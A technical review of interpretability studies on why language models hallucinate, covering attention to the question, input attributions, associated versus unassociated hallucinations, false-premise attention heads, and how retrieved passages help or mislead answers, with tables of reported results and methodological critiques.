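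Ryu and colleagues disabled the MLPs rather than attention to the question, so their experiment does not replicate the layer curve. Their results do show that fabricated words can depend strongly on the same layers. Unusually large drops in probability were more common for hallucinated tokens than for other tokens. An older study, *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024), disabled entire self-attention layers in several open models. It associates hallucinations mainly with the first and last layers and suggests that the middle layers may contain factual knowledge.

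### Attention to the question before the model answers

A large study of answers that models generated themselves found a similar link between attention to the question and correctness. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. In a question about the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born, for example, the constraint is his name. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the constraint, just before the model produced its answer, so the length of the answer could not affect the measurement.

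Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on ten datasets totaling over 40,000 prompts. On questions about players' birth years, accuracy increased with the size of the vectors that attention carried from the name to the last token. They also compared models of different sizes on the same questions. When only the larger model attended strongly to the name, relative to its own maximum, it was often the only one to answer correctly.

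They then trained a probe, SAT Probe, to predict from attention weights whether an answer was correct. Its input from each head is the largest attention weight from the last token to any constraint token. The table compares the probe with the model's confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer.

| What the prompt asks for | Accuracy, 7B | AUROC of attention, 7B | AUROC of confidence, 7B | Accuracy, 70B | AUROC of attention, 70B | AUROC of confidence, 70B |
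|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A basketball player's birth year | 18% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| A film's director | 58% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A person's citizenship | 63% | 0.71 | 0.51 | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| A person's mother tongue | 48% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| A word with a given first and last letter | 29% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 36% | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Across all three models and ten datasets, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.98. It was higher than confidence's AUROC in 12 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, lower in 17, and equal in one. Combining the two usually gave the best results, so attention contains some information that confidence does not. For the 7B and 13B models, attention from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as attention from all layers on most datasets.

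The probe can learn that high attention in a particular head is a sign of error, so a high AUROC alone does not show that correct answers come with more attention. The evidence that they do comes from the comparisons of total attention, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues illustrate mainly with the birth-year questions. They also found cases in which a model attended to the constraint and still answered incorrectly.

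The main alternative explanation is familiarity. Models answer more accurately about well-known people, and attention to a player's name correlated with the player's popularity (rank correlation of at least 0.65). A model may attend more to familiar names and also know more about those people, without the extra attention causing the correct answer. Popularity alone predicted correctness less well than attention did (AUROC of 0.74 versus 0.81 for the 7B model). But Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured popularity by counting links on each player's WikiData page, which only roughly indicates how often a name occurred in training. They did not block or increase attention to the constraints, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

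### Concentrated and diffuse attributions

Another hypothesis is that a model concentrates on a few important words when it answers correctly and spreads its attention across the question when it fabricates. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) proposed this in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* and tested it with input attributions, which estimate how much each question token contributed to the first token of the answer.

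They calculated these scores with Integrated Gradients. This method moves the input vectors in small steps from a baseline of zeros, $x'$, to their actual values, $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\Phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the generated token and $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of input $j$. Snyder and colleagues used 50 steps and combined the values for each token into one score by taking the length of its attribution vector.

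Two examples from Falcon-40B illustrate the hypothesis. When asked on which Mediterranean island the resort town of Sliema lies, the model correctly answered Malta, and the attributions concentrated on "town" and "island". When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and the attributions spread across the question. Even the first example is an odd fit, because "town" and "island" indicate what kind of answer the question needs, but only "Sliema" identifies Malta.

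The pattern did not hold across the full experiment, which covered six OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon models from 2022 and 2023. Snyder and colleagues asked them general trivia questions and questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces, without a reference text. They measured how widely the attributions were spread with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the total attribution. For four tokens with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.59. For four equal shares it is 1.39. The hypothesis predicts higher entropy for fabricated answers. Snyder and colleagues found slightly higher entropy for fabricated answers to the trivia questions, but lower average entropy for fabricated answers to the other three kinds of question. The differences were small in both directions.

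Classifiers that used the attributions to detect fabricated answers also performed poorly. Their AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.68, and was below 0.5 in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and individual dataset. Results well below 0.5 suggest that some classifiers learned patterns that did not carry over to new questions, so a better classifier might find a useful signal. Classifiers that used self-attention scores from the last layer did better, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.81. For Falcon-40B, classifiers based on internal states improved with layer depth, but by less in the later layers. This doesn't fit Duan and colleagues' claim that middle layers are the best for detecting hallucinations.

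Newer work on attention weights found the opposite of the proposed pattern. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far attention departs from an equal spread over all tokens. For $n$ tokens, this divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-H$$

so a higher value means more concentrated attention. In the four-token example it is 0.80 for the unequal shares and 0 for the equal ones. The values tended to be higher for incorrect answers, especially among the most extreme cases, and the difference was concentrated on names and numbers. Attention over the prompt tokens alone still predicted correctness, but less well than attention over the answer tokens.

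This result does not directly contradict the hypothesis of Snyder and colleagues, because attention weights and input attributions measure different things. A head that gives most of its attention to an attention sink would also have a high divergence, even if it ignored the important words in the question. The possible range of the divergence grows with the number of tokens, which complicates comparisons between short and long inputs.

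*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) raises a different doubt about attention to the question. It compared attention weights in ten correct and ten incorrect model-generated answers. The weights differed substantially for the two tokens immediately before the current one, but hardly at all for earlier tokens. Once an answer is a few words long, those earlier tokens include the whole question. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to measure attention to the question and to recent answer tokens separately.

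### Tests on newer models

Cheang and colleagues came closest to replicating the blocking experiment, using LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They had each model complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured the change in the model's output with Jensen-Shannon divergence. This avoids two problems in the earlier experiment, because the models wrote the answers themselves and the length of a supplied answer played no role.

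LLaMA gave 8,787 wrong answers. For 7,381 of them (84%), blocking the subject changed the output no more than it did for the average correct answer. For Mistral, the figure was 86%. Among correct answers, it would be about 50% if they were evenly distributed around their average. Correct answers therefore probably depended more on the question, as Duan and colleagues found, although some wrong answers depended on it just as strongly.

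Cheang and colleagues also blocked attention from the subject to the last token in windows of five layers, so the number of blocked layers did not shrink towards the top. Blocking again affected the 84% of wrong answers with weak dependence much less than the correct answers. This is only weak confirmation, because a similar measurement had been used to separate these wrong answers from the others. Corrupting the subject's hidden states is a more independent test, and it showed the same difference.

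The difference may still reflect how familiar the model is with the subject more than whether the answer is true. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct and 94% were wrong answers that depended only weakly on the subject. In the most popular group, the figures were 52% and 34%. If a model knows nothing about a person, blocking the name removes little that could have affected the answer.

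*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible mechanism. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into simpler components, to identify directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. Changing the hidden states along these directions could make a model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused to answer. In an initial analysis, these changes also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the last token. A model could therefore attend weakly to a name because it doesn't recognise it.

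In that case, increasing attention to the question would help only when the model has relevant knowledge to retrieve. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, the model lacks the knowledge needed to give Brenda Johnston's birthplace and may complete the sentence with "Portland". More attention to her name would not supply the correct city.

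## Fabricated answers that depend on the question

Duan and colleagues found that blocking the question changed correct answers more than fabricated ones on average, but some fabricated answers depend on the question as strongly as correct ones do. For instance, a model's learned link between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead it to a true answer to one question and a false answer to another. Cheang and colleagues argue that the model's internal processing is much the same in both cases, so its hidden states can't reliably distinguish true answers from false ones.

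### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false answer. An associated hallucination comes from a learned association with the subject of the question, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace. An unassociated hallucination doesn't rely on such an association, as when a model that knows nothing about a person names a plausible city. They labelled each model's answers as follows:

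1. The model completed sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. Cheang and colleagues compared each answer with the entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. If a simple match failed, a second language model judged the answer.
3. They measured how much blocking attention to the subject's name changed the output, and used the average change for correct answers as a threshold. They labelled wrong answers above it as associated and the rest as unassociated.

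| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

The threshold divides a continuous quantity in two. A wrong answer just below the average counts as unassociated, even though it depends on the name as much as many correct answers do.

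The label also doesn't show why an answer depends on the name. If the question is who Sergei Ivanov's father was, a model that knows nothing about Ivanov can still guess a Russian first name. Blocking Ivanov's name would remove this clue and could change the output considerably, so the guess might count as associated. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship because models can often guess the answer from superficial patterns, but a person's name also narrows down the likely names of their parents.

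### What follows from the labels and what doesn't

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that further blocking tests add little, because the labels already come from one. They treat two other tests as independent evidence, one that corrupts the hidden states of the subject's tokens and one that corrupts those of the last token. Both strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but had less effect on unassociated hallucinations. The test on the subject's tokens is only partly independent, because information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention. If blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the subject's states shouldn't change it much either.

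Cheang and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring hidden states without intervening. In LLaMA, the states at the subject's name had about the same norm for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but a norm about 5% smaller for unassociated ones in layers 10 to 15. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the last-token states of different questions in the same group had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to 0.5 for unassociated ones. They suggest that information about each subject moves the state in a different direction, and that without this information, the wording the questions share has more influence on the state.

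They also measured how well the groups separate, using the silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. For LLaMA, it was 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, and 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers. The figures for Mistral were 0.33 and −0.001. Even when the coefficient is near zero, a trained probe might still find a small difference related to truth.

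### Detecting these errors and training a model to refuse

To test this, Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, then tested them on 200 new answers from each group. The last row of the table comes from a separate test that compared five sampled answers to each question. The table gives two values for Mistral where the paper's main text and appendix disagree.

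| AUROC of a detector that uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 or 0.59 | 0.81 or 0.89 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
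| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 or 0.57 | 0.84 or 0.81 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The labelling rule explains part of this gap too. It separates wrong answers by how strongly they depend on the subject, so a detector that responds to dependence can easily identify those with weak dependence but has little signal for identifying those with above-average dependence. But the rule does not explain why a probe with access to the whole last-token state reaches only 0.69 for associated hallucinations. This result is the strongest evidence for Cheang and colleagues' argument, although a probe trained on more than 2,000 answers might do better.

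An AUROC of 0.69 is still reliably above chance, so the hidden state contains some information related to truth, but not enough for a useful detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the LLaMA probe caught 60% of associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of correct answers. When the task was to detect unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and flagged 8% of correct answers. The results also limit Yuksekgonul and colleagues' finding that attention to a name predicts a correct answer. A detector based on that attention works well only if most of the errors are unassociated hallucinations.

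Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers to others. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to those. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it evidently didn't distinguish between these two groups.

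Associated hallucinations are more common for well-known people, rising from 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, to 14% of its answers about the most popular. As a share of wrong answers, they rose from about 1% to 29%. A detector tested mainly on obscure people may therefore do worse on the people users ask about most.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested the effect of misleading associations more directly. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a person's surname predicted facts such as their birth city, and varied only how often it did. Some hallucination detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them failed when the surname determined the fact 90% of the time. Stronger associations also made refusal training less effective in models from 100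 million to 1 billion parameters.

Wang, Dong and colleagues then gave SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. The more often the names in a question and its answer occurred in the same Wikipedia articles, the higher the models' stated confidence was and the more consistently they repeated their answers. For the two smaller models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions whose names occurred together most often. The researchers could not control how often names occurred together, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. But the result agrees with the controlled experiment and suggests that the problem isn't limited to small models or to Cheang and colleagues' labels.

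### Finding the words that trigger an error

Blocking the subject tests one part of the question that the researcher has chosen in advance. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, instead search for any combination of words that triggers the same error in many different prompts. They measure the association between words $s$ in the input and words $o$ in the output as

$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ in output}\mid s\text{ in input})}{P(o\text{ in output})}$$

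Suppose Elton John appears in 2% of a model's outputs overall, but in 10% of those where the prompt mentions *The Lion King*. The association between the two is then $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Calculating it exactly would require every possible input, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from many generated sentences that contain random parts of the original prompt.

In one of their examples, the model Olmo-7B has to continue a text about a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. The film's title was enough to raise his probability, even in a sentence that gives no reason to choose him and denies a connection with the film.

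### Questions with a false premise

On this account, a false statement in a question can cause an error by strengthening the association with a wrong answer. For example, a question might ask why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he received the 1921 prize. Yuan, Cao and colleagues studied such questions with the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 in *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024). They collected facts about prizes and films that the model gave correctly when asked directly. They then replaced one item in each fact with a false one and inserted the result into four question templates.

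The 13B model answered 24.3% of the 4,004 film questions correctly, compared with 100% of the direct questions. The direct score is 100% because the test included only facts the model gave correctly when asked directly, so most of its errors on the film questions did not come from missing knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues first traced information flow with saliency scores. After each prize question, they added a sentence that the model had to complete with the correct fact, then measured how much the last token drew on each part of the question. It drew mainly on the false item in early layers, more on the subject in middle layers, and on the false item again in late layers. Both the early-layer scores for the false item and the middle-layer scores for the subject were higher when the model hallucinated. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the false item disturbs recall and that the middle layers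 counteract this.

The scores alone don't establish this, because they don't show the direction of an effect. They could also be higher in the hallucinated cases just because the model gave the correct completion a lower probability.

Yuan and colleagues got stronger evidence from patching. They ran the original question and saved the output of every attention head, then did the same after replacing the false item with a placeholder such as "XX". Next, they reran the original question with one head's output taken from the placeholder run and all the other heads' outputs kept as they were in the first run. If this made the correct fact more likely, that head had been contributing to the error. In the 7B model, a few heads in the first 16 layers had a much larger effect than the others. Yuan and colleagues call them false premise heads.

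Their method for reducing these errors, FAITH, sets the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the false item. It changed 5 of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model and 15 or 20 of the 1,600 in the 13B model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the unchanged model and the best of three existing methods.

| Questions | Model | Unchanged | Best existing method | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
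| Prizes | 7B | 14.4% | 23.2% | 38.6% |
| Prizes | 13B | 4.8% | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Films | 7B | 46.5% | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| Films | 13B | 24.3% | 37.5% | 59.0% |

Changing randomly chosen heads instead left accuracy on the film questions almost the same, at 46.2% for the 7B model and 23.9% for the 13B model. The improvement therefore depends on which heads the method changes. Changing heads identified with prize questions also raised the 7B model's accuracy on film questions, to about 77%. For the 13B model, accuracy ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on which template Yuan and colleagues used to find the heads.

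There is less reason to expect the same heads to matter in other models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* used a different measure to select heads that predict wrong answers, and found none in the same position in all three models it tested.

FAITH also requires knowing which words in the question are false, and anyone who knew that could correct the question instead. Yuan and colleagues report no test on questions with true premises, where the same change might remove information the model needs. They count an answer as correct only if it contains the true item, so a reply that rejects the premise but doesn't give the right date counts as an error.

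Even so, the experiment is good evidence about the cause of these errors. Reducing the influence of one part of the question made the answers more accurate, whereas Duan and colleagues suggest making models rely more on the question. Which approach helps depends on whether the relevant part of the question is true.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the models were less certain when they hallucinated, with an AUROC above 0.9 for the 13B model. But their best measure of uncertainty treats correct and incorrect sampled answers differently, so it can't detect hallucinations when the correct answer is unknown.

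### When the wording makes a model miss a fact

The unchanged 7B model's accuracy ranged from 24% to 79% across the four film templates, although they used the same facts. Wording can also cause errors when a question contains no false premise. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote up to four prompts for each type of fact and selected facts that Llama 2 7B Chat gave correctly with one prompt but not with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the information provided.

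Jiang and colleagues then looked for the correct word inside the model using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into vocabulary scores as if it came from the final layer. At the last token of the prompt, the correct word ranked first at some layer before the output layer in an average of 78% of cases for successful prompts, but only 31% for failed ones. In most failures, the model apparently never retrieved the fact. In some others, the correct word became prominent around layer 20 of 32 but lost its lead in later layers, where the MLPs lowered its score and raised that of the wrong word.

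A classifier that used the output word's probability at each layer separated successful from failed prompts with 88% accuracy. This doesn't mean it could detect 88% of fabricated answers, because Jiang and colleagues also count uncertain and irrelevant replies as hallucinations, including the one about Barrow. They examined roughly 200 errors by hand and found that 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise how a reply such as "not clear" begins. Jiang and colleagues also divided the data at random, so prompts about the same fact could appear in both the training and test sets.

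Unlike Cheang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found little connection between errors and the subject's popularity. This is probably because they kept only facts that the model had given correctly at least once, which excludes most of the obscure people it has no information about.

One correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact, because the model may have guessed. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly until someone rephrases them, and for this reason it treats inconsistency between wordings only as a practical signal of unstable knowledge. Researchers can strengthen the evidence by using more wordings and choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess.

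### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Sometimes the question and the accompanying passage don't contain enough information for an answer. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, give the example of a story about a fish called Asta. A reader can tell from the story what the fish was called, but not whether Asta and his friends were excited.

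Kim and colleagues measure how much the passage $C$ helps the model predict the words of the question $Q$ at each layer, then add up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}I=\sum_{\ell}\big[H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(Q\mid C)\big]$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next word of the question at layer $\ell$, and $\varnothing$ means there is no passage. On three datasets, the score distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than the existing methods it was compared with. On a fourth, SQuAD, it was correct for 74.8% of questions, compared with 51.8% for a probe on the last layer. But on Natural Questions the score and the probe were almost equal, at 55.9% and 55.2%.

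The formula doesn't include the model's answer, so the score can at most identify a risky question, not predict whether the model will fabricate an answer or respond that it doesn't know. The score also depends on the instructions. Kim and colleagues use "ambiguous prompts" mainly to mean unclear instructions, not questions with several possible meanings. Scores were lowest without any instruction and highest with a direct instruction to determine whether the question was answerable. In a sample of 100 QuAC examples, however, the average scores with that instruction were nearly identical for answerable and unanswerable questions (0.322 and 0.321). A higher score after a clearer instruction therefore doesn't mean that the model is better at recognising unanswerable questions.

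Even a model that can recognise an unanswerable question may still answer it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work that found signs that hidden states encode whether a question is answerable, even when the model invents an answer.

### How well dependence predicts truth

Cheang and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how often strongly dependent answers are correct. They don't report how many correct answers lie above their threshold, but the threshold is the average for correct answers, so this estimate assumes that half of them do. For LLaMA, about 1,750 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones would then depend strongly on the subject, so 55% of the strongly dependent answers would be correct, compared with 19% of the weakly dependent ones.

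Strong dependence would therefore raise the chance that an answer is correct from 29% to only 55%. Weak dependence is more useful as a warning, at least for questions about a specific person, because an answer that barely changes without the person's name is probably a guess. These percentages would differ for another set of questions, depending on how much the model knows about the subjects and how many misleading associations it has learned.

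Measuring how much an answer depends on the subject also doesn't show whether the rest of the question is true. An answer about Einstein's 1920 prize can depend on both his name and the false date. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, such as retrieved documents, because associated hallucinations are so hard to detect from the model's hidden states.

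## The reference text: when it corrects an answer and when it misleads

A passage in the prompt can supply a fact the model lacks, but it can also cause the model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a correct one. Duan and colleagues measured how adding a passage changes the awareness score on 1,000 HaluEval questions. The score is positive when correct answers change the direction of the final hidden state more than fabricated answers do.

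| Model | Score with passage | Score without passage | Negative scores with passage | Negative scores without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.137 | 0.044 | 28% | 44% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.144 | 0.085 | 7% | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 0.074 | −0.162 | 30% | 78% |

The last two columns estimate the share of questions with a negative score from the published test statistics, assuming a normal distribution.

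The passage raised the average score for all three models, most for the chat model. Without the passage, the chat model scored −0.162, which means fabricated answers turned its hidden state further than correct ones did, probably for more than three quarters of the questions. The score doesn't show that the model would have given the fabricated answers itself.

Duan and colleagues conclude that relevant knowledge helps a model identify hallucinated answers. The answers were the same with and without the passage, so their length and style alone can't explain the change. But the hidden state may depend on whether an answer agrees with the passage, not on whether it is true. A falsified passage would distinguish these explanations, though Duan and colleagues used only the original passages. If the score changed sign when the Kentucky passage gave the highway number as 70, it would be tracking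 agreement with the passage.

### When the passage states the answer

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, tested what a model relies on when a passage supplies the answer. They gave LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) 1,209 factual sentences to complete, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". GPT-4 wrote a short passage for each sentence. Each passage stated the answer exactly once, near the start.

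They then used attention knockout to block the last token's attention to specific parts of the prompt. Blocking its attention to the subject in the question lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5% in both models. Blocking its attention to the answer word in the passage lowered the probability by up to 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Geva and colleagues had found that blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but they used older models and prompts without a passage.

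Wadhwa and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which the model relies on the passage and makes minimal use of its parametric knowledge. The knockout results support part of this claim. The last token evidently depends much less on the subject's name when a passage is present, but a passage about the Space Needle probably names it too, so the name in the question may be redundant. Most of the answer's probability also survived when the last token could not attend to the answer word. That surviving probability could come from parametric knowledge, or from later tokens that had already collected the answer from the passage.

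The attention measurements support the same conclusion, but less strongly than one of the paper's captions suggests. Wadhwa and colleagues measured the norm of each position's attention contribution to the last token and averaged only the top 5% of the values.

| Average contribution to the last token | LLaMA-2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, no passage | 9.0 | 72.6 |
| Subject, with passage | 5.6 | 10.7 |
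| Answer word in the passage | 7.1 | 20.9 |

According to the caption, the answer word contributes five times as much as the subject, but by the averages in the text, it contributes 1.3 times as much in LLaMA-2 and twice as much in Phi-2.

The third test was causal tracing, which adds noise to part of the prompt and then restores one internal state at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on only 50 examples because it is slow on longer prompts. In LLaMA-2, restoring the MLP output at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by 0.2 without a passage and by 0.0375 with one. The researchers take this as proof that the subject no longer triggers recall from the model's weights when a passage is present.

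However, the noise covers only the subject when the prompt has no passage, but covers both the subject and the entire passage when it has one. With a passage, the restored output has to raise the answer's probability while the passage tokens still contain noise, so its effect could be smaller even if the model used its parametric knowledge just as much.

The passages also limit what the study can show about hallucination. Each was short, well written and correct, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that real search results are much noisier. Where the model already knew the fact, its parametric knowledge agreed with the passage, so the tests can't show which the model would follow if the two conflicted.

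### Four stages between passage and answer

Wang, Ren and colleagues examined how information from a passage moves through all the layers of a model. They tested five LLaMA and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They measured attention between the "key", meaning the answer words in the passage, and three other parts of the prompt: the rest of the passage, the question, and a closing message that asks for the answer. They infer four stages from these measurements.

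1. Refinement: in the early layers, the key and the rest of the passage interact strongly, and the model works out what the passage contains.
2. Elicitation: information from the key flows into the question tokens.
3. Expression: starting about a quarter of the way through the layers, information from the key flows to the closing message, where the model produces its answer.
4. Contestation: in roughly the last quarter of the layers, this flow weakens while the passage and parametric knowledge compete to determine the answer.

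The stages overlap. The evidence for contestation is the weakest, partly because it relies on saliency scores, which don't show the direction of an effect. Wang, Ren and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that both the passage's answer and the model's own answer began to emerge in the middle layers. This is consistent with competition, but the two answers could also develop without either suppressing the other.

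To test the elicitation stage, they blocked attention between the key and the question during one stage at a time and measured how the probability of an answer changed. They did this with passages that contained the answer, related passages that lacked it, weakly related passages and unrelated ones. Blocking attention during elicitation changed the probability more when the passage was more relevant. They conclude that the model assesses the passage's relevance at this stage and then uses the passage accordingly.

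The paper gives three accounts of what the block changed. The formula measures how far the probability of the passage's answer falls, the text describes an increase in the expression of the passage's knowledge, and the figure caption describes a fall in the probability of the model's own answer. The test therefore suggests that the route through the question matters, but it doesn't show which answer the route favours. Even a clear fall in the probability of the passage's answer wouldn't show where the model assesses relevance. If a relevant passage contributes more to the answer, cutting one of its routes will have a larger effect wherever the model assesses relevance.

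### True and falsified passages

Wang, Ren and colleagues also made a falsified copy of each passage by replacing the correct answer with an incorrect one. The model's attention connected the false answer to the passage, the question and the closing message in much the same way as it had the true one.

Wang, Ren and colleagues measured how strongly the attention and MLP outputs in each layer favoured the answer in the passage. When they replaced the true answer with a false one, the MLPs' contribution fell notably, but attention's did not change significantly. So attention to a passage can indicate that the model is using it, but is almost no help in judging whether the passage is right.

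Wang, Ren and colleagues conclude that the MLPs help verify the accuracy of the passage. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because an MLP has no access to the outside world and can respond only to how well the passage fits what the model learned in training. They chose passages whose answers overlapped little with the model's own, but the weights may still have given the true answer some support, probably more than they gave the false replacement. If the training data often repeated an error, the MLPs might favour that error over a correct passage.

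The Kentucky question illustrates why using a passage and answering correctly are separate matters. The true number is 60.

| Number in the passage | Number in the answer | Supported by the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 70 | No | No |
| 70 | 70 | Yes | No |
| 70 | 60 | No | Yes |

With a correct passage, support and truth coincide, so a test that uses only correct passages can't tell which of them a method detects.

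### Passages that lack the answer

Search systems return irrelevant passages more often than falsified ones. Wang, Ren and colleagues compared LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy without a passage, with a "gold" passage that contained the correct answer, and with a "noisy" passage drawn at random from the search results. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. It also includes an experiment in which they switched off some of the model's neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs.

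| Passage | Neurons switched off | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22.41 | 58.62 | 16.95 | 32.66 |
| Gold | None | 42.24 | 78.74 | 46.89 | 55.96 |
| Gold | Memory | 39.66 | 68.97 | 39.55 | 49.39 |
| Gold | Passage | 37.93 | 63.22 | 28.81 | 43.32 |
| Noisy | None | 9.48 | 35.06 | 5.71 | 16.75 |
| Noisy | Memory | 6.03 | 30.46 | 3.43 | 13.31 |
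| Noisy | Passage | 10.93 | 36.78 | 6.43 | 18.05 |

A gold passage raised average accuracy by 23 points, and a noisy one cut it roughly in half. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 58.62% without a passage to 35.06% with a noisy one. If the questions were the same, the noisy passage made the model miss at least 40% of the questions it answered correctly without a passage. A looser measure that accepts extra words shows the same pattern, with averages of 36.96 without a passage, 63.38 with a gold one and 19.72 with a noisy one, so the wording of the answers doesn't explain it. The instructions may explain some of the drop, because they told the model to extract its answer from the passage.

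For the neuron experiment, Wang, Ren and colleagues first had to decide which neurons belong to which source. They recorded how often each neuron is active when the prompt contains a gold passage and when it contains no passage, and converted the two frequencies into shares $p_{\text{passage}}$ and $p_{\text{memory}}$ that add up to 1. They then calculated

$$\text{KAPE}=-\left(p_{\text{passage}}\ln p_{\text{passage}}+p_{\text{memory}}\ln p_{\text{memory}}\right)$$

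Knowledge activation probability entropy (KAPE) is calculated from each condition's share of a neuron's combined activation rates. A neuron active in 45% of cases with a passage and 5% of cases without one has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a KAPE of 0.33. A neuron equally active in both conditions has the maximum KAPE, 0.69. Wang, Ren and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest KAPE, kept those that were active often enough, and labelled them passage neurons or memory neurons.

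With a gold passage, switching off passage neurons lowered the score by 12.64 points, and switching off memory neurons lowered it by 6.57. With a noisy passage, switching off passage neurons raised the score by 1.30 points, while switching off memory neurons lowered it by 3.44. Qwen-2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern. With a noisy passage, switching off the passage neurons raised its average from 6.17 to 7.47 (the paper prints 8.80, which doesn't match its own results for the three datasets). Wang, Ren and colleagues conclude that switching off neurons can shift a model's reliance between the passage and its memory.

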